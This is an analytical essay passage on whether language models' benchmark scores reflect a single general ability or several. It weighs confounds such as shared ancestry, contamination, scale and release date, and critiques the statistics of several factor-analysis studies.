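Suppose half the models in a sample come from a weak family and half from a strong one. Within each family, scores on two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The strong family averages 4 points higher on both tests, so each family's average is 2 points from the overall average. This gap adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each test, for a total of 5, and gives the tests a covariance of 4. Their correlation is therefore 4/5, or 0.80. A factor analysis of many such tests would produce a strong general factor with loadings of about 0.89, even though a model's score on one test doesn't help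 predict its score on another once its family is known.

The 2024 data show signs of such a split. Kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, is 0 for a bell curve, −1.2 for an even spread and −2 for scores split equally between two values. It ranged from −1.47 to −1.64 for the two history tests and the three knowledge tests. Many models were probably close to guessing on these questions while many others could answer most of them, which would help explain why these tests correlate at 0.94 or more. The five sets of mathematics questions have no such clear split but still correlate at 0.64 on average.

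A better way to deal with ancestry is to compare models within a family. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, using data on more than 1,500 leaderboard models. They treated the base model, the original that developers fine-tune, as a common cause that could make unrelated abilities appear linked. Among models fine-tuned from four popular bases, general problem solving still appeared to improve instruction following, which in turn appeared to improve mathematics.

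Shared ancestry therefore does not explain every link between abilities, but the links within model families may not form a general factor. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, whereas a general factor would raise both. The link between instruction following and mathematics was more stable.

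### Shared training text and contamination

Models from different families also learn from much of the same text. A factor reflects only differences between models, so this shared text can contribute to the factor only if models' exposure to it differs, for example because some developers use far more text than others.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a more serious form of the problem. Kearns notes that models can reach unrealistic scores by memorizing them. If a model has memorized a single benchmark, its score there will be out of line with its others, which tends to weaken correlations. But if some models have seen many benchmarks and others few, the first group's scores all rise together, as in the example of the two families. Holding parameter count constant would not remove this effect, nor would comparing models within a family if some developers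 had fine-tuned theirs on test questions.

Selective release could have the opposite effect. Kearns observes that companies may publish only the models that do well in internal tests. Leaving out the weakest models narrows the range of ability, which usually lowers correlations.

### Whether scale refutes a general ability or explains it

Even if a full measure of scale accounted for the entire general factor, a general ability could still exist, because scale might produce it. Ilić cites a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence in people. A much higher correlation would make brain size a better explanation of intelligence, but it would not show that intelligence was an illusion. Similarly, holding model size constant may remove part of a real ability along with the confound.

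Scale could also produce the factor without any general ability. Larger models might learn more separate facts and skills, which would act like the independent bonds in Thomson's sampling theory.

Both accounts predict correlations with size, so these correlations cannot settle which is right. A more useful experiment is to improve one ability while keeping the model's size fixed, and see whether others improve too. In a small experiment of this kind, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on difficult mathematics problems rose. They suggest that some gains of this kind come from following the test's instructions better, with no improvement in mathematical reasoning. Many tests would share that skill, but it is much narrower than general ability.

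## The case for several abilities, and results from other tests and newer models

Researchers analyzing language models' test scores have reported one, three or eight abilities, depending on which tests and models they included and what criterion they used to choose the number of abilities.

### Three factors in an early sample

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity supported three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers labeled them comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as mathematics and abstract patterns) and language modeling (predicting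 the next piece of a text).

The factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 against the usual threshold of 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave similar groupings.

The three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modeling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modeling. Applying the method that recovers loadings from three tests to these three factors gives a general factor on which comprehension loads at 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modeling at 0.43. This factor would account for about 48% of the variance in the three abilities and would be almost the same as comprehension. Three correlations are too few to test whether a general factor exists, but the calculation shows that the same scores can be described as three abilities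 or as one general ability above three narrower ones. The average correlation of 0.56 between the individual tests also means that their first principal component must explain at least 58% of the variance. The disagreement with Ilić is therefore partly about whether to report the general factor or the narrower ones.

The lower level carries information that a single score would hide. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modeling, so it may improve one while harming the other. Ilić and Gignac's battery could not have revealed this trade-off, because it did not measure how well models predict ordinary text. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for profiling AI abilities, attributes the conflicting results partly to batteries that are too narrow. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests for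 people that were varied enough.

Model size correlated with all three abilities: 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modeling. Holding size constant would reduce the correlations between the abilities to about 0.25, 0.14 and −0.04. Size could therefore explain most of the correlation between the abilities in this sample. Kearns, however, found substantial correlations between tests after removing the effect of size. With only 29 models, these estimates are very imprecise.

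### Eight factors and the rule for counting them

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for several abilities in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialized knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Removing 30% of the models changed the factors little. The team could also use a new model's scores on 12 tasks to estimate its scores on the rest.

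The count of eight factors, however, depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, along with a target of explaining 85% of the variance. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, so the Kaiser rule is lenient for a dataset of this shape.

They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. If one ability raises scores on every task, this requirement spreads that ability's effect across several factors, so the analysis could not have found a general factor above the eight. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No task loads above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task.

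Maimon and colleagues compared their results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73. A simple average of the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86, though Maimon and colleagues argue that a few tasks account for the higher figure. The skill scores may still help someone choose a model for a particular job.

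### One large dimension in other data

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component weighted mathematics and programming more heavily, and the third mainly programming.

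Ruan and colleagues included only base models in this analysis, so the result does not depend on the many fine-tuned copies that complicate leaderboard samples. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also used the components to predict how models would perform as agents carrying out tasks over many steps. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's results. Programming ability was especially important for these predictions, so the smaller components were useful even though they accounted for little of the variance.

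*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. It then evaluated ten models on three tests adapted from psychology: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changed without warning. The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to some quite different tasks.

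The image version of the pattern test did not follow this trend, as its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. Still, visual reasoning could plausibly be a separate ability. Across the three tests, the models did worse with images than with text, whereas people found the image patterns easier.

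*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar result for creativity, with one factor explaining 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. The share was still 76.8% after the effect of fluid reasoning was removed, so creativity may involve more than reasoning. However, removing one measure of reasoning does not remove everything that creative tasks share with ordinary benchmarks, so the factor could still be largely the general one.

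Overlap between questions also makes shorter benchmarks practical. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, Gignac and Ilić found that scores on their short versions correlated with scores on the full benchmarks at about 0.90. Human intelligence tests usually have 15 to 60 questions, so people could realistically take the same short tests as the models. But overlap within a benchmark does not show how many abilities a collection of benchmarks measures.

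### Claude models and agentic tasks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, computer use and games. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using similar cases, which adds uncertainty to a component this small.

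Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce a positive manifold.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and the Claude models of 2024 and 2025 did not become equally strong in advanced mathematics. But a general ability does not rule out specialization, since a person can be good at most things and still have trained more in one of them.

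### Release date and the decline Krakauer reports

Developers try to improve everything at once, which creates a problem for any sample of models that spans several years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within subject categories and 0.68 across them. It notes that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

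Krakauer tried to remove this effect. The dataset covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each core benchmark. Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date and analyzed the remainder, and also analyzed models released within shorter periods.

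| Sample | Models | Benchmarks | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dates | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| All dates, date trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Release date therefore inflates the general component but does not create it. After the adjustment, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71.

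Krakauer interprets the lower rows as a rise and fall of the general factor. Until early 2024, companies mostly improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data, and abilities improved together. Later models diverged. Some, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, use extra computation to reason before answering, which helps more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts. Others rely on tools such as code interpreters. Krakauer argues that these changes are creating a second dimension of ability, though the evidence is only suggestive.

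The samples are too small to establish a decline. If the true share were about 85% in both of the periods with seven models, each estimate would have a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 12, so a fall of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% by the later period. Models that score near the top of a test have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if no model specializes.

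The last row is even weaker evidence. Four models with unrelated scores on four tests would produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance on average, close to the 64% Krakauer found. Krakauer also gives the second eigenvalue as 1.88, which is inconsistent with that 64%. The eigenvalues for four tests must add up to 4, and the first accounts for 2.56, so the second can be at most 1.44. The benchmarks were also designed for models without tools, so they are poorly suited to showing what tool use has changed.

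Parallel analysis retained no second component in any sample large enough to test, but this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems. For the 19 models, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, leaving 0.50 for the other four combined. A second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.48 to be retained, so the test could not have retained one even if the scores also reflected smaller abilities.

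Krakauer's other evidence is that the benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once the first component is removed. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of trade-offs, such as knowledge at the expense of programming, but the result follows from the arithmetic. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one test must therefore be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally and always sum to zero, the variance of their sum is proportional to 5 + 20 × (average correlation), which must equal zero. The average correlation is then −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

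The differences between pairs of tests could still point to group factors. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a remaining correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, as factors for hard reasoning and step-by-step execution would predict. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the earlier seven-model sample to 0.13 in the later one. These groupings also concern only the 10% of the variance that the first component does not explain.

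### A larger test with agentic benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is a better test of whether a single dimension still describes the abilities of newer models. Zhu used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and fixed the main hypotheses in advance. The core sample had 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones, which cover professional work and tasks that require several steps or tools.

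The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis retained only one factor. The economic benchmarks separated from the others only when Zhu extracted three factors, and two of the three pairs of factors correlated at about 0.7.

In that three-factor version, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Zhu also notes that the adjustment removes real progress, since newer models benefit from better data and methods.

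Parallel analysis again made a second factor hard to detect. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, so a second factor would have needed nearly two thirds of the remaining variance to pass. Zhu therefore also tested prediction by leaving out one economic benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Three factors also predicted the academic benchmarks slightly better.

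The gain appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Part of it could come from better weighting, because a plain average counts every benchmark equally even if some measure the general ability much better than others. The result is still reasonable evidence for some structure beyond one score, but it is a small addition to a very large common dimension. *PACE* (2026) relies on the same overlap when it proposes predicting agentic scores from cheaper tests, arguing that both require skills such as planning and writing code.

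### Whether AI has an IQ

The forum post *There is no IQ for AI* argues that people plan for AI risks as if AI had a single IQ that rises past certain thresholds. Others in such debates cite Ilić's factor as evidence that something like an IQ exists. The factor studies support using one score to rank current language models on familiar kinds of tests, but a model's rank does not establish which tasks it can do or when it will acquire a dangerous skill.

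A shared scale for models and people is harder to justify, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but difficult for models. To address this problem, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch AI's single capability score to four skills.
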